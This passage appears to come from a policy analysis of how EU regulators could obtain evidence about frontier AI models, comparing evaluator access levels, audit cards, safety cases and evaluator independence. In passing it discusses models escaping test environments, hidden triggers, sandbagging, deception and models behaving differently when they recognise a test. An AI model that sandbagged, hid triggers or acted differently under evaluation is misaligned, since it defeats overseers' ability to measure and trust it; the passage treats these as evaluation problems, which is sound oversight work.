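*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published on 24 November, also reports questions to the two companies. Neither source mentions a decision demanding access to a model, although the Commission could have made such a decision without announcing it.

The Commission's authority over pre-release tests is also in dispute. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the tests take place in real-world conditions. Some experts therefore think the Act doesn't apply to the break-ins. A Commission official argues that it can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. A request about a model already on sale should be harder to dispute.

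### Levels of access compared

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits. Charnock and colleagues cite that paper for the claim that black-box methods have been unreliable at finding jailbreaks and hidden triggers. Casper also co-wrote the newer paper, so it doesn't independently confirm the earlier one.

Later evidence supports part of this argument. Some of the prompting tools that did best in Sheshadri and colleagues' comparison need special access, as does further training to reveal hidden ability. The case for access beyond ordinary conversations is therefore stronger than the case for access to activations in particular.

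| Access | What an evaluator can test | Cost | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Refusals, jailbreaks and, with a helpful-only version, capabilities | Lowest | Low, but a dishonest evaluator could misuse a helpful-only version |
| Outputs and reasoning text | Also whether the model refused or lacked the ability, and whether it mentioned a test | More material to read | Transcripts may contain dangerous details |
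| Activations and logits | Also signs of sandbagging or deception, and the probability of rare replies | A special interface and specialist staff | Evaluators may work out parts of the model's design |
| Weights | Almost any experiment, including changes to the internals and new kinds of training | Highest, in computing, engineering and time | Someone may steal the model |

Logits can save a lot of testing. Suppose Model A has a 0.1% chance of starting its reply with a particular harmful sentence. A tester who sees only outputs needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that sentence at least once, while a tester with logits can calculate the probability by running the model over the sentence once. Gradients can help evaluators look for hidden triggers, because some triggers leave unusual patterns in them, as Tlaie and Farrell describe.

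Evaluators rarely need their own copy of the weights, because they can run most experiments through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's computers. But as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried full white-box access to a closed commercial model.

One proposal is to match evaluators' access to the level of risk. Outputs and reasoning text may be enough for a minor update. For a large jump in capability, evaluators would need logits and the ability to train the model further. They would need full access if the model's release depends on the evaluation. This seems sensible, but someone has to judge the size of the jump before the evaluators start, probably from the developer's own benchmark scores.

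### Proposals for better reports

An audit card is a standard form for recording the context of an evaluation. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that it cover who did the work, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the result. The evaluators should also state their assumptions and limitations and justify their methods.

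Staufer and colleagues scored 20 existing reports, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive) on each item. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for the evaluators' selection and pay. Thirteen reports had no information on access, and 17 had none on selection and pay. The scores measure how much the reports disclosed rather than how good the tests were, and newer reports may disclose more. A form like this takes little effort to fill in and makes omissions easy to notice, but a developer could fill in every box and still have run a poor test.

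A safety case goes further by giving a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power have long written them. For Model A, the main claim might be that it won't help an amateur make a nerve agent. The argument might be that the model refuses 99% of such requests and that filters catch 90% of the remaining harmful answers, so only 0.1% get through. Once this is written down, an official can see that the argument assumes the two safeguards fail independently. If disguised requests that get past the model usually get past the filters too, the true figure could be close to 1%.

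The Code requires developers to justify releasing a model. This justification resembles a safety case, but it doesn't have to connect each claim to its evidence as a safety case does. One weakness of a safety case is that its author wants to release the model, so officials could ask someone else to write the case against release.

Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public taxonomy of the points where developers make judgement calls. At each point, the developer would state its choice and the principle behind it. For example, OpenAI counts refusals as successes in some capability tests, which is partly a value judgement about which error is worse. If most developers made the same choice, the AI Office could ask the others why they hadn't.

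The taxonomy wouldn't require fixed safety standards, so it could remain useful as the technology changes rapidly. But it would produce no new evidence about any model, and a company can write a polished defense of a bad choice. It would work best alongside the transcripts.

The most ambitious proposal is to embed outside evaluators in the company. Anthropic has committed to this, and Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts for advice on embedded evaluations. Evaluators who stay for months could see unreported tests and examine models that the company uses internally before release.

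Embedded evaluators could also come to share their hosts' assumptions, and a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic made its commitment only days after withholding Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute before release. The evaluators would be more credible if a public authority paid them and received their findings directly.

### Secrets, theft, delay and dependence

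Developers have some good reasons not to hand over everything. A skilled evaluator may be able to work out the size of a model's layers from the probabilities it gives to tokens. An evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. These risks can justify limiting who sees the evidence, but they rarely justify keeping it from a regulator. The European Commission must assess outside experts' security arrangements before it appoints them, and its rules restrict the disclosure of business secrets. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that details of how a developer trains its models should go only to governments, while information about risks and safeguards should also go to independent experts and to other developers that share their own.

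Theft of the weights is more serious, because nobody can recall a stolen model and the thief can remove its training to refuse harmful requests. A Commission spokesperson gave The Decoder no specifics when asked how the Commission would protect its access to models. Keeping the weights on the developer's computers, using temporary accounts and recording everything an evaluator does all help protect them. But those records could also show the developer what the evaluators are testing, so the Commission can order the developer to turn off its logging. The Commission could keep its own records instead, so that someone would still notice a theft.

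There may not be enough qualified people to do this work. The Code lets a developer go without outside evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but the developer must then account for the extra uncertainty. The AI Office's few dozen safety staff can't examine the activations of every new model either. This is a strong argument for asking for transcripts first and reserving specialists for the models that cause the most concern.

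Testing also takes time, and a developer in a close race may see twenty business days as a long delay. If it keeps training the model during testing, the results may describe a version that nobody will use. The evaluators could do the slow work on an early version and repeat the most important tests on the final one.

The hardest problem may be that evaluators depend on developers. A firm that relies on a developer for access, and perhaps for its fee, has a reason not to upset it. The AI Office is developing a system to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

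Requiring strict independence would exclude many of the most experienced evaluators, because they have worked with the large developers. When the Commission appoints its own experts, it has to consider their contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months, but such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify them. That seems a fair compromise as long as the public can see the contracts.

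### A headline score rewritten

Suppose a developer's report contains the sentence "Model A refuses 99% of harmful requests." A fuller version, with invented figures, might read as follows.

> Between 3 and 7 March, the developer's staff sent 1,000 harmful requests to the 1 March version of Model A, once each, in English, with no system prompt and no filters. Model A refused 990 (99%; the 95% confidence interval for new requests from the same source is 98.4% to 99.6%). Six of the ten failures were among the 100 requests about biological weapons, where the refusal rate was 94% (89% to 99%). An AI grader marked the replies. Outside experts read all ten failures and judged that three gave real help. They also checked 200 random passes and found no errors, a check that would probably have revealed a problem if the grader had missed more than 13 failures. With the product's filters on, two of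 the ten harmful answers still reached the user. A helpful-only version correctly answered 71 of 100 questions about dangerous laboratory work, so safety depends on the refusals and filters rather than on a lack of knowledge. Model A mentioned a test in 300 runs and refused 299 of them, compared with 691 of the other 700, but ten failures are too few to tell whether this difference is due to chance. The developer doesn't know how often Model A recognised a test without mentioning it, or what mechanism produces its refusals. It hasn't tested other languages, attackers who keep trying, or versions that customers have trained further. The developer will withdraw this claim if an outside team finds a prompt that gets harmful answers past the filters for more than 5% of weapons requests, or if a new version refuses fewer than 98% of the same 1,000 requests.

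This version is much less flattering, mainly because of the figures for biological weapons. The original sentence gave an official no reason to start with that category. An official who read this version would probably ask to see the three answers that gave real help, and then have an outside team attack the model in that category for 20 business days with the filters on.
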